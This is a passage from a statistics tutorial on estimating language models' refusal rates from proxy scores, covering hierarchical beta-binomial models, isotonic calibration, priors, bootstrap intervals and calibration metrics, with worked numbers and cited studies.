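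An average can hide such differences. In another of their tests, a judge compared two small models on 80 prompts and preferred each about half the time. But the first model won with probability above 0.75 on 23 prompts, and the second did so on about 20 others. On 27 GAIA questions, one run without random sampling gave 17 correct answers, although only about six questions had a success rate above 0.9. The posteriors also show which prompts need more responses. Kher and colleagues chose prompts this way on two agent benchmarks and needed 43–44% fewer runs to estimate how many tasks exceeded a chosen success rate.

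A fixed prior can bias the average when the behaviour is rare. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how often various attacks succeeded against two small models, with 25 responses per prompt. On one set of attacks the raw success rate was 0.04. One comparison method, which gave each prompt its own uniform prior with mean 0.5 and weight 2, estimated 0.07. This matches the formula, which gives $(1 + 25 \times 0.04)/27 = 0.074$. A prior fitted to all prompts would have had a mean close to the observed rate.

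### Overdispersion

*Overdispersion* means that counts vary more than they would under a binomial distribution with a common rate. The table shows the probability that A1 would refuse a prompt a given number of times in ten responses, if its mean refusal rate is 0.20. One column assumes that every prompt has that rate, and the other assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

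| Refusals in ten responses | Share of prompts, common rate | Share of prompts, varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 54% |
| 1 to 4 | 86% | 27% |
| 5 to 9 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 3% |

A binomial model that uses the score but has no prompt effects treats the 12,000 verdicts as independent given their scores. If prompts with the same score still differ in how often models refuse them, its intervals for the mean rate and the slope are too narrow because they leave out the design effect.

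Prompt and model effects remove much, but not all, of this problem. Because the effects are additive, if two models have equal scores on a prompt, the one with the higher model effect always has the higher predicted rate. But real models are less consistent than this. A1 may refuse a question about kitchen knives that A2 answers, yet answer a question about painkillers that A2 refuses. A1's tendency to refuse the knife question then affects all ten of its verdicts on that question.

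The *beta-binomial* version of the model lets the rate for each combination of prompt and model vary around the value that the formula predicts:

$$k_{ij} \sim \text{BetaBin}\big(n_{ij},\ \kappa p_{ij},\ \kappa(1-p_{ij})\big)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the rate that follows from the intercept, slope and effects, and $\kappa$ is the concentration. The smaller $\kappa$ is, the further the actual rates can be from $p_{ij}$; when $\kappa$ is large, they stay close to it and the model behaves like the binomial one. Verdicts within one combination of prompt and model have a remaining correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$, so with $\kappa = 4$ the correlation is 0.2 and ten verdicts count as about 3.6 independent ones. Estimating $\kappa$ requires repeats, as does estimating the intraclass correlation of a single model. An extra normal effect for every combination would serve the same purpose as $\kappa$.

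Studies of other outcomes find that this extra variation is large. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted a Rasch model with a single concentration parameter to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and to Toolathlon, where agents use software tools. The beta-binomial version fitted both markedly better than the binomial version. The ranking of the systems hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. An evaluator who uses the binomial version will therefore usually rank the models correctly but claim too often that adjacent models differ.

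*HoF-Bench* (2026) reports how much a beta-binomial Rasch model improves on the fit of a binomial one. In this benchmark, ten language models search source code for 95 known security flaws, with four passes per flaw in each of two conditions. AISLE, a company that sells tools for detecting such flaws, found the flaws and built the benchmark. Of the combinations of model, flaw and condition with at least one success, 62% succeeded in only one to three of the four passes. The study compared the statistical models by expected log predictive density, which sums the log-probabilities that a model gives to observations left out of the fit. The beta-binomial model scored 155 higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21.4. Giving each flaw its own sensitivity to model ability did not improve the beta-binomial model.

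Luettgau and colleagues reached a similar result on GAIA, where models usually passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. A beta-binomial model had better predictive accuracy than a binomial model with the same predictors. It also beat a null model that left out reasoning effort, which they took as evidence that effort matters. But the null model was a plain binomial, so the two models differed in both their distribution and their predictors. To test whether a proxy score helps, an evaluator should compare two fits that differ only in whether they include the score.

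### Predicting for a new prompt

The most common mistake in using a hierarchical model is to set the prompt effect to zero for a prompt with no verdicts. This gives the refusal rate for a prompt in the middle of the distribution of prompt effects, which is not the average refusal rate over prompts.

Suppose a new prompt's score and the model effect give log-odds of −2, and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.5. With a prompt effect of zero, the predicted rate is 0.12. A prompt one standard deviation above the middle has log-odds of −0.5 and a rate of 0.38, which is 0.26 higher. One standard deviation below, the log-odds are −3.5 and the rate is 0.03, which is only 0.09 lower. The increases outweigh the decreases, so the average over all prompts is higher than 0.12:

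$$E[\theta] = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2+u)}}\ \text{Normal}(u;\ 0,\ 1.5^2)\ du \approx 0.19$$

A common approximation divides the log-odds by $\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,\sigma_u^2}$, here 1.33, and gives 0.18. Setting the effect to zero therefore understates the refusal rate by more than a third. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error, because prompts really do differ. When the log-odds are above zero, setting the effect to zero overstates the rate instead.

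The evaluator can do the averaging by simulation:

1. Take one plausible set of values for the intercept, slope, model effect and $\sigma_u$ from the fit.
2. Draw 1,000 prompt effects from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_u$.
3. Add each one to the new prompt's log-odds, convert the results to rates and average them.
4. Repeat with other plausible sets of values, and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty of the prediction.

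The same steps work for a beta-binomial model, because the extra variation has a mean of $p_{ij}$ and leaves the average unchanged. Software does not always do this averaging. For example, the standard prediction function in the R package lme4 accepts new prompts only if the user allows them, and then sets their effects to zero.

The averaged curve is also flatter than the curve for a typical prompt. A slope of 0.3 becomes about $0.3/1.33 = 0.23$ after averaging. An isotonic map estimates the averaged curve directly, so a plot comparing it with the hierarchical model should show the hierarchical model's averaged curve.

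Averaging gives the expected rate, which may be far from a given prompt's rate. If the log-odds of refusal have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, 95% of prompts have refusal rates between 0.01 and 0.72. For prompts that already have verdicts, the evaluator should use their estimated effects, which are much more precise.

If six models answer the same new prompt, the simulation must use the same prompt effect for all six. Drawing a separate effect for each model gives the right averages but treats six correlated results as independent. The same rule applies when comparing A1 with A2. The evaluator can calculate the difference between their average rates for each set of plausible values and look at how that difference varies across the sets.

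Luettgau and colleagues suggest comparing the models' intervals instead. They conclude that two models differ if the intervals don't overlap, and that they perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The rule for equality is unsafe because a model with few judged responses has an interval so wide that it may contain almost any other model's. To claim that two refusal rates are practically equal, the evaluator should show that the difference between them is probably smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.

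### Probabilities over several attempts

Averaging over prompts matters even more for quantities that depend on several responses. Suppose users ask A1 the same question three times, and the evaluator wants the probability that A1 refuses every time. With a mean refusal rate of 0.20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, averaging $\theta^3$ over a beta distribution gives 0.088. Cubing the mean rate gives only $0.20^3 = 0.008$, which is too low because most of the repeated refusals come from a few prompts with high rates. Cubing each prompt's raw share of refusals in five responses gives 0.108 on average, which is too high because chance makes some of the shares too extreme.

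Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested fitting a distribution of rates first and then calculating measures from it. They used 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per task, and tried to recover the results from a few of those attempts. They fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions. For 60 attempts, they predicted the probability that every attempt succeeds and a summary of the probability that at least one does.

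With five attempts per task, the average error was 13 to 15 percentage points for the raw shares and 1 to 7 for the mixture, depending on the data set. The largest improvement was on a set of 3,600 science questions, where a single beta distribution was enough every time. Wang also found that a beta distribution fits the spread of per-question success rates well.

The mixture loses its advantage for quantities that involve no more attempts than each task received. On the two collections of mathematics problems, the raw shares were more accurate for these quantities. In the example, an evaluator with ten responses per prompt can estimate the probability of three refusals in a row by counting how many sets of three responses consist only of refusals. The evaluator needs a fitted distribution to estimate the probability of 60 in a row.

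The uncertainty is large when there are few tasks. On AIME 2025, with 30 problems and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models and all three measures that Tironi and colleagues checked. This is a lenient test, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of problems, while the 80-attempt results come from the same 30 problems.

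### Related prompts

The formula assumes that prompts are unrelated apart from their scores. If the prompts are 20 requests, each worded ten ways, the evaluator can add a request effect with its own standard deviation, so that $u_i$ covers only differences between wordings of the same request.

When no labels show which prompts are related, prompts can be grouped by their text. Llewellyn and colleagues clustered prompts by embedding similarity and gave all prompts in a cluster the same success probability. They treated the number of clusters as unknown and estimated it partly from the verdicts. Their data came from running four sets of attacks from Garak, a toolkit for testing language-model security, on Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B.

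Clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% and improved the predictive density in every case. Counting each prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The results are evidence that the wording of a prompt predicts its rate, but they come from two very small models and from attack prompts, many of which are variations on one idea. Llewellyn and colleagues also spread each human-labelled cluster's prompts over the five test folds, so test prompts usually had closely related prompts in the training data. The test therefore doesn't measure performance on new kinds of prompt.

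Clustering can change which model looks safer, partly because it changes the quantity being estimated. On one set of attacks, the raw success rate was 0.31 for Mamba and 0.21 for Pythia. The clustered model, which weights clusters equally rather than prompts, gave 0.26 and 0.24. If a large cluster of near-duplicates suits one model, weighting prompts equally exaggerates the difference. But if the 200 prompts reflect how often users ask each kind of question, weighting clusters equally gives rare questions too much influence.

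Giving every prompt in a cluster the same rate also makes the intervals too narrow. For Mamba on those attacks, the clustered model's 95% interval was 0.24 to 0.28, while the same model with human-labelled clusters estimated 0.20. Including both a request effect and a prompt effect avoids this assumption by letting related prompts have similar but not identical rates.

### Priors

A Bayesian fit needs a prior for the intercept, the slope and each standard deviation. Because the intercept is in log-odds, a prior that looks vague can strongly favour extreme rates. For example, a normal prior for the intercept with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 puts about 65% of its probability on typical refusal rates below 1% or above 99%.

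Luettgau and colleagues use a prior standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of the probability on rates between 0.12 and 0.88. That range suits many capability tests and is acceptable for a refusal rate near 0.20. The prior is a poor choice for a behaviour that occurs in 0.05% of responses, where the log-odds are −7.6. An evaluator who expects a rare behaviour should centre the prior lower and make it wider.

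They use half-normal priors, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, for the standard deviations. On GAIA, the prior for the differences between tasks had a scale of 0.5, which gives only a 0.3% probability to a standard deviation above 1.5, the value in the worked example above. With many prompts, the prior has little effect on the estimate. If 200 prompt effects had a true standard deviation of 1.5, the prior would lower the estimate only to about 1.47. Even so, a scale of 1.5 or 2 would be a more natural choice for refusals, because some prompts are almost always refused and others almost never are.

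A *prior predictive check* reveals such problems before any fitting. The evaluator draws parameter values from the priors, simulates 12,000 verdicts and looks at the resulting refusal rates. If most simulated models refuse everything or nothing, the priors need changing. After fitting, the evaluator can double the scale of each prior and refit to see whether the results change. Llewellyn and colleagues ran a similar check on their prior for the number of clusters and found that only strongly informative versions changed the results.

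### Checking the fit

Software usually fits the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that wanders through the possible parameter values and spends more time on the plausible ones. The evaluator runs several such chains from different starting points and has to check that they agree. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 steps to keep. They look at these diagnostics:

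- R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1.
- Divergences are steps where the numerical method broke down, and there should be none or almost none.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. They recommend at least as many as the number of steps kept per chain.

Divergences are common in hierarchical models because the prompt effects must be small whenever $\sigma_u$ is small, which confines the chain to a very narrow region. The usual remedy is to write $u_i = \sigma_u z_i$ and sample the $z_i$, which have a standard normal prior whatever the value of $\sigma_u$. This makes the model easier to fit without changing it.

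Even when the software has converged on the posterior, the statistical model may describe the data poorly. The evaluator can test this with a *posterior predictive check*, which simulates new verdicts from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. For the invented data, a good comparison is the number of prompts that each language model refused in all ten responses or in none. If A1 refused 40 prompts all ten times and the simulations produce only 15 to 25 such prompts, the fitted model understates the variation, and the evaluator should try the beta-binomial version. Comparing real and simulated refusal rates in each range of scores, separately for each language model, can reveal a curved relation or a slope that varies.

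The model comparisons in *HiBayES* and *HoF-Bench* don't test predictions for new prompts. *HiBayES* uses the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), and *HoF-Bench* approximates leave-one-out cross-validation. Both methods estimate how well a statistical model predicts one missing observation when the rest, including other language models' results on the same prompt, stay in the data. They therefore have the same weakness as a row split and can favour a statistical model that predicts badly on new prompts.

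To test how well the model predicts verdicts on new prompts, the evaluator has to refit it with whole prompts left out, then calculate the joint probability of all the verdicts on each held-out prompt, averaging over that prompt's unknown effect. In the invented example, the 60 verdicts on each prompt share one such effect.

### What few models and families can show

The invented data contain 200 prompts but only six models and three families, so an evaluator can estimate the variation among prompts much more precisely than the variation among models or families. The table gives the 95% interval for the population standard deviation if every sampled effect were known exactly and the standard deviation among them were 0.5.

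| Kind of effect | Number of groups | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| Models | 6 | 0.31 to 1.23 |
| Families | 3 | 0.26 to 3.14 |

With three families, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. In practice the range is even wider, because the evaluator has only estimates of the effects. The six models aren't independent draws, since two models from one family may share a tendency to refuse. Adding a family effect describes this structure correctly, but the standard deviation of that effect remains almost unknown.

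When there are few groups, the prior strongly influences the estimated standard deviation between them. One example in *HiBayES* has only two groups, coding and reasoning questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had success rates of 0.47 and 0.84. These rates are 1.8 apart in log-odds, so each lies 0.9 from the midpoint. The prior for the standard deviation between groups was half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. A rough calculation suggests that this prior lowers the most plausible standard deviation from 0.9 to about 0.3.

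The two success rates hardly change, since they are based on 1,257 and 6,768 answers. But a prediction for a third type of question would use the standard deviation of 0.3, so its interval would be much too narrow. An evaluator has the same problem when predicting refusal rates for D1, which comes from a family with no verdicts. The width of D1's interval depends mainly on the prior for differences between families, so the evaluator should report the prediction under several such priors. Judging more prompts from the same six models would not narrow the range, because estimating how much families differ requires verdicts on more families.

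## Testing and choosing a calibration on unseen prompts

In the invented example, the evaluator held out 40 prompts, with 2,400 verdicts, when fitting the isotonic map and the hierarchical model. Either method can predict each language model's refusal rate on each of these prompts. The hierarchical model was fitted without verdicts on them, so its predictions average over the unknown prompt effects. An evaluator who is still choosing between calibrators should compare them by cross-validation on the other 160 prompts and use the 40 only to test the one chosen.

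### What to compute

The simplest check is to subtract the mean judged rate from the mean predicted rate separately for each language model. Differences of 0.04 for A1 and −0.04 for A2 would cancel in the pooled average but could reverse the order of the two models.

To find out whether the predictions are too extreme, the evaluator converts each prediction $p$ to log-odds and fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

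$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual refusal rate among responses with prediction $p$. Perfect calibration gives a *calibration slope* $b$ of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0, the judge labels 75% of responses with a prediction of 0.90 as refusals, and 25% of those with a prediction of 0.10. The intercept is easier to interpret if the evaluator estimates it in a second regression with the slope fixed at 1. It then measures a general shift, so an intercept of 0.5 means that a prediction of 0.20 should have been about 0.29.

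This regression should leave out prompt effects. Including them would push the slope above 1 even for perfectly calibrated predictions, because the curve for a typical prompt is steeper than the curve averaged over prompts. An isotonic map can predict exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. The evaluator has to clip these predictions, and the slope then depends partly on the clipping value.

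The evaluator can calculate the squared error for individual verdicts, which gives the Brier score, or for the rates over ten responses.

The *log score* on the counts is the log-probability that the fitted model gave to the number of refusals the judge found. It tests the predicted spread as well as the predicted mean. If the prediction is 0.20 and A1 refuses all ten times, a binomial distribution gives this outcome a log-probability of −16.1, while a beta-binomial distribution with the same mean and an intraclass correlation of 0.5 gives it −3.4. An isotonic map predicts only a mean, so the evaluator should use the training prompts to estimate a spread for it before comparing it with a beta-binomial hierarchical model. Otherwise the hierarchical model may score better only because it allows for more variation.

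A reliability plot for each language model shows where its predicted rates are too high or too low. The evaluator groups prompts with similar predictions and plots each group's mean judged rate against its mean prediction. If the predictions are well calibrated, the points scatter around the diagonal. Forty prompts make only five groups of eight, so a plot of the out-of-fold predictions for the 160 training prompts will show more detail.

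### The noise floor and the baselines

Even a perfect prediction doesn't match the judged rate exactly, because ten responses are a small sample. If a prompt's true refusal rate is $\theta$, the judged rate over $n$ responses differs from it by a root mean square of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{10}} \approx 0.126$$

An evaluator who sees a typical error of 0.13 on such prompts should therefore not try to improve the calibrator. The error floor is lower for prompts that A1 almost always or almost never refuses. The average square of the floor is the within-prompt variance divided by the number of responses per prompt.

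The table gives the expected squared errors for A1 if the proxy score accounts for half of the variance between prompts. As before, the mean refusal rate is 0.20 and the intraclass correlation is 0.5.

| Prediction for A1 | Squared error, single verdicts | Squared error, rates over ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 for every prompt | 0.160 | 0.088 |
| Best possible use of the score | 0.120 | 0.048 |
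| Each prompt's true rate | 0.080 | 0.008 |

The best use of the score lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.120, a reduction of a quarter. No prediction could get below 0.080, so this is half of the possible reduction.

The first baseline to beat is one overall rate for all prompts and models, calculated from the training prompts. The second is one rate per model. If the six models' refusal rates are 0.08, 0.12, 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, predicting 0.20 for everything gives a Brier score of 0.160, and predicting each model's own rate gives 0.151. The improvement is small, even though the highest refusal rate is more than four times the lowest, because most of the variation in verdicts comes from prompts and chance. A calibrator that beats the first baseline but not the second may have learned only which models refuse more.

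### Intervals from whole prompts

All these measures would change with a different set of 40 test prompts. The evaluator can estimate by how much with a *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the test data:

1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40 test prompts, with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all 60 verdicts on each prompt drawn, and include them again each time the prompt recurs.
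3. Calculate the measure on this sample, for example A1's mean predicted rate minus its mean judged rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used the same method with 1,000 samples to account for dependence between responses to one prompt.

Resampling individual rows would treat A1's 400 test verdicts as independent. In the table's second case, the difference between A1's predicted and judged rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.048/40} \approx 0.035$. Resampling rows gives $\sqrt{0.12/400} \approx 0.017$, half the correct value, and a nominal 95% interval of that width would contain the true difference only about 67% of the time. Even with the correct interval, a bias of less than 0.07 in A1's rate could easily go unnoticed with 40 prompts.

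The evaluator compares two calibrators by calculating both errors on the same bootstrap sample and recording the difference. Suppose one calibrator makes the best use of the score and the other is always off by 0.05. For A1, their expected squared errors differ by 0.0025, but with 40 prompts the standard error of that difference is about 0.0035. The evaluator would need about 300 prompts for the difference to reach two standard errors.

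This bootstrap keeps the fitted calibrator fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from fitting it. They also don't apply to other language models. If the test prompts include several wordings of one request, the evaluator should resample requests instead of prompts.

### Expected calibration error

Many studies reduce calibration to one number, the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts the responses into bins by predicted rate and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

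$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\big|$$

Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts, with mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and observed refusal rate $\bar y_b$. The formula takes absolute values, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets a positive value. The table gives rough expected values for A1 in the invented example, assuming the predictions make the best possible use of the score and so have no true calibration error.

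| Test prompts | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Using fewer bins lowers the noise but can hide errors, because predictions that are too high at one end of a bin can cancel predictions that are too low at the other. With a single bin, the calibration error is the absolute difference between the mean predicted rate and the mean judged rate. Two studies with different numbers of prompts or bins can therefore report very different calibration errors for equally good calibrators.

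An evaluator who wants to report the calibration error can compare it with the values expected under perfect calibration. To get these, the evaluator simulates verdicts from the predicted rates many times, including the variation between prompts with the same prediction, and calculates the error each time. By this comparison, an observed error of 0.09 from 40 prompts and ten bins would not be evidence of miscalibration.

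### Good calibration with little prediction

A calibrator can have almost no calibration error and still predict hardly better than a constant. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight language models rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness. They used the model's confidence as the score for predicting whether a rating fell within a set distance of the human one. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model, one measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its rating.

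An isotonic fit cut this measure's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.007 for how pleasant an emotion a text evokes, but the Brier score fell only from 0.233 to 0.214. Similarly, for formality, the calibration error fell from 0.138 to 0.033 and the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.220.

Predicting a constant would probably have done as well on the emotion ratings. Other results for the same ratings suggest that about 30% of them were close enough to the human ones, in which case predicting 0.30 every time would give a Brier score of 0.21. The calibrated predictions bunch around the average, which Wang and colleagues call *resolution collapse*. It is unclear from the paper whether the test texts were separate from the fitting texts. If they overlapped, the low calibration error was nearly guaranteed, since an isotonic map matches the average outcome in every block of its fitting data.

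They also compared the isotonic map with three simpler methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve with a slope and an intercept, and beta calibration adds a third parameter to allow an asymmetric curve. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by one positive number. The table shows averages over nine data sets, with confidence measured by token probabilities for DeepSeek-R1-7B and by a stated confidence for GPT-5-mini.

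| Method | DeepSeek-R1-7B, calibration error | DeepSeek-R1-7B, Brier score | GPT-5-mini, calibration error | GPT-5-mini, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.231 | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| Platt | 0.028 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Beta | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.160 |
| Isotonic | 0.029 | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.162 |
| Temperature | 0.156 | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.249 |

Platt, beta and isotonic calibration are nearly tied in Wang and colleagues' table, and temperature scaling has the worst Brier scores of the four. Wang and colleagues still prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the differences between predictions. Temperature scaling divides log-odds by a positive number, which can't move a prediction across 0.5. GPT-5-mini was usually confident and usually outside the tolerance, so temperature scaling could do little more than shrink its predictions towards 0.5, and a constant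 prediction of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25. A refusal proxy that gives probabilities above 0.5 for a behaviour with a rate of 0.20 would have the same problem.

Calibration can also make a score worse. On 422 sentences about US monetary policy, an isotonic fit raised the calibration error of DeepSeek-R1-7B's token-probability score from 0.030 to 0.138. It also raised the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.272, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. The model's ratings had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.01), so its confidence probably carried little information, and the isotonic map may have fitted mostly noise.

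If the predictions feed into another analysis, the evaluator should check the result of that analysis too. Wang and colleagues used the monetary-policy sentences to estimate how strongly the tone of central-bank minutes depends on inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with labels from GPT-5-nano. Keeping only sentences on which GPT-5-nano stated a confidence above 90 was supposed to improve the labels, but it moved the slope further from the human result, to 0.0261.

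### How much the choice of calibrator matters

Several reasonable calibrators often perform almost equally well. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used calibrators to predict how much the average human rating rises when items with higher proxy scores are given more weight. They fitted each method on 30% of the items, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. On human-rated summaries, the average error was 0.0117 for an isotonic map, 0.0119 for a formula with two coefficients, 0.0128 for a smooth spline and 0.0301 for binned averages. The order of the first three varied across the four data sets, but binned averages always had the largest error of the four methods.

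When Choi and colleagues also used the proxy scores of the test items, without their human ratings, the isotonic map had the lowest error on three of the four sets. An evaluator estimating a refusal rate can do the same, because the proxy scores for the target prompts are available. However, items from the same prompt could fall on both sides of a split, so the study doesn't test the methods on unseen prompts. The study also predicts a change in average rating, which a calibrator could get right even if its estimates of the average rating itself were wrong.

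The choice matters more when one method is much more flexible than the data can support. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, calibrated the verdicts of up to seven language-model judges to reference labels. The flexible method was a table with a separate estimate for each combination of verdicts. With three possible answers each, seven judges can produce 2,187 combinations, and a few hundred labels would leave most of them without data. The simpler methods combined the verdicts into one score and often then applied an isotonic map.

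Zhu and colleagues compared the table with simpler methods, using 30 random splits that kept items from the same source together. In 20 comparisons with between 20 and 800 labels for fitting, the simpler methods had the lower squared error 16 times, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 11 of them. On the benchmark LLMBar, with 300 labels, the error was 0.186 for the simpler methods and 0.203 for the table. On invented data in which the label depended on the exact combination of six verdicts, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered all the combinations. The table is more flexible, but it therefore improves on the simpler methods only when the relation is complex and there are enough labels to learn it.

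The study also measures the extra error from choosing between candidates with limited data. On LLMBar, the version of the table chosen on separate validation data had a test error of 0.203. Choosing the version with the lowest test error would have given 0.194, though that figure is partly due to luck. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the worst-case extra error from choosing among $C$ candidates with $n_V$ validation labels grows as $\sqrt{\log C / n_V}$, so trying 42 candidates instead of two multiplies it by 2.3. When prompts have repeated responses, the evaluator should use the number of prompts, not verdicts, as $n_V$.

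A sensible rule for near-ties is to take the simplest calibrator whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The evaluator should calculate that standard error for the difference between the two calibrators' errors, by resampling whole prompts.

### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

A score that can't separate responses to the same prompt can still agree well with the judge overall, because some prompts draw far more refusals than others. Landesberg studied this in *best-of-N selection*, where a system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The test used 5,000 prompts from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the data set included a reference label for each response's quality.

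The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Choosing among four responses by score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have made. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. One reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of the pairs tied.

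Most of the overall agreement came from the prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so agreement within prompts contributed only about

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

of the correlation of 0.47. Isotonic calibration doesn't help with the selection because it never reverses the order of two scores. In a test of five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but changed the improvement achieved by 0.3 percentage points, in the wrong direction.

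The mix of test data also affects overall agreement. When Landesberg added deliberately poor responses, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Adding obviously harmful requests to the 200 harmless prompts would probably raise a refusal proxy's AUROC in the same way.

Estimating one model's average rate doesn't require ranking responses to the same prompt. The refusal-opening proxy can't rank A1's responses this way, because all ten responses to a prompt share a score. But comparing A1 with A2 depends on how their scores and refusal rates differ on the same prompts. In this invented case, comparing their scores gives the wrong answer on every prompt.

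| Prompt | Model | Score | Judged rate | Isotonic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knives | A1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Kitchen knives | A2 | −2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Baking bread | A1 | −8 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Baking bread | A2 | −9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The correlation between score and judged rate is 0.91 across the four rows. Subtracting each prompt's average changes it to −0.95. The isotonic map predicts an average rate of 0.325 for both models, although the judge found 0.25 for A1 and 0.40 for A2. A hierarchical model could use model effects to correct these averages, but the correction would come from the judge's verdicts on both models, not from the proxy.

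Evaluators who compare models should report the within-prompt correlation next to the overall one. With six models, the within-prompt correlation remains uncertain no matter how many prompts they use, because each model's general tendencies recur on every prompt.

### Isotonic map or hierarchical model

None of these comparisons includes a hierarchical binomial model, so the evaluator has to choose by purpose and by cross-validation on their own prompts.

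The isotonic map works best for estimating an average rate from a thousand or more prompts with equal numbers of responses to each. It is especially useful when the relation between score and rate has an unusual shape. Suppose the refusal rate jumps from 0.02 to 0.65 over a narrow range of scores and then stays level, because about a third of the responses that begin with "I can't" go on to help. The isotonic map can follow both the jump and the plateau, whereas a logistic curve has to keep rising towards 1 and so would predict too many refusals at the highest scores. Refitting the isotonic map on resampled prompts gives an interval for the average rate, but not for the rate of one new prompt.

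With 100 prompts and a relation close to a logistic curve, the hierarchical model will usually predict better than the isotonic map, because it describes the curve with only a few parameters. The error in its fitted curve falls roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, while the isotonic map's falls with the cube root. Using eight times as many prompts therefore divides this error by about 2.8 for the hierarchical model and 2 for the isotonic map. If the relation is not logistic, part of the hierarchical model's error remains however many prompts the evaluator adds.

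The hierarchical model's advantage is greater when the evaluator needs rates for individual prompts, especially if some prompts have far more verdicts than others. Partial pooling automatically accounts for the unequal numbers of verdicts and gives an interval for each rate, whereas an isotonic map's prediction depends only on the score.

With 200 prompts, as in the running example, either method could perform better. For the average rate of models that the judge has already assessed, the difference between them will often be too small to detect, and the isotonic map is simpler to explain. For rates on particular prompts, the hierarchical model is the better starting point.

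### Combining the two

An evaluator who needs rates for individual prompts but doubts the logistic shape can put a flexible curve inside the hierarchical model:

$$\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = g(x_{ij}) + u_i + v_j, \qquad g(x) = \alpha + \sum_{k} \delta_k\,\mathbf{1}[x > c_k], \qquad \delta_k \ge 0$$

The curve $g$ starts at $\alpha$ and rises by $\delta_k$ when the score passes the cut-off $c_k$. No step is negative, so the curve never falls. The prompt effect $u_i$ and the model effect $v_j$ work as before. About ten cut-offs, with equal numbers of prompts between them, are enough for 200 prompts. A prior that favours small steps keeps the curve from following chance variation.

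A two-stage version works with standard software:

1. Fit isotonic maps by cross-validation and use them to predict a rate for each training prompt and model from the other folds.
2. Clip these predictions, convert them to log-odds, and use them in place of the proxy score in the hierarchical model.
3. Refit the isotonic map on all the training prompts, and use its output as the score for new prompts.
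4. Average the hierarchical model's predictions over the unknown effects of the new prompts.

The slope in step 2 will usually be above 1, because the isotonic map estimates the flatter, averaged curve. If the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, the slope should be about 1.3.

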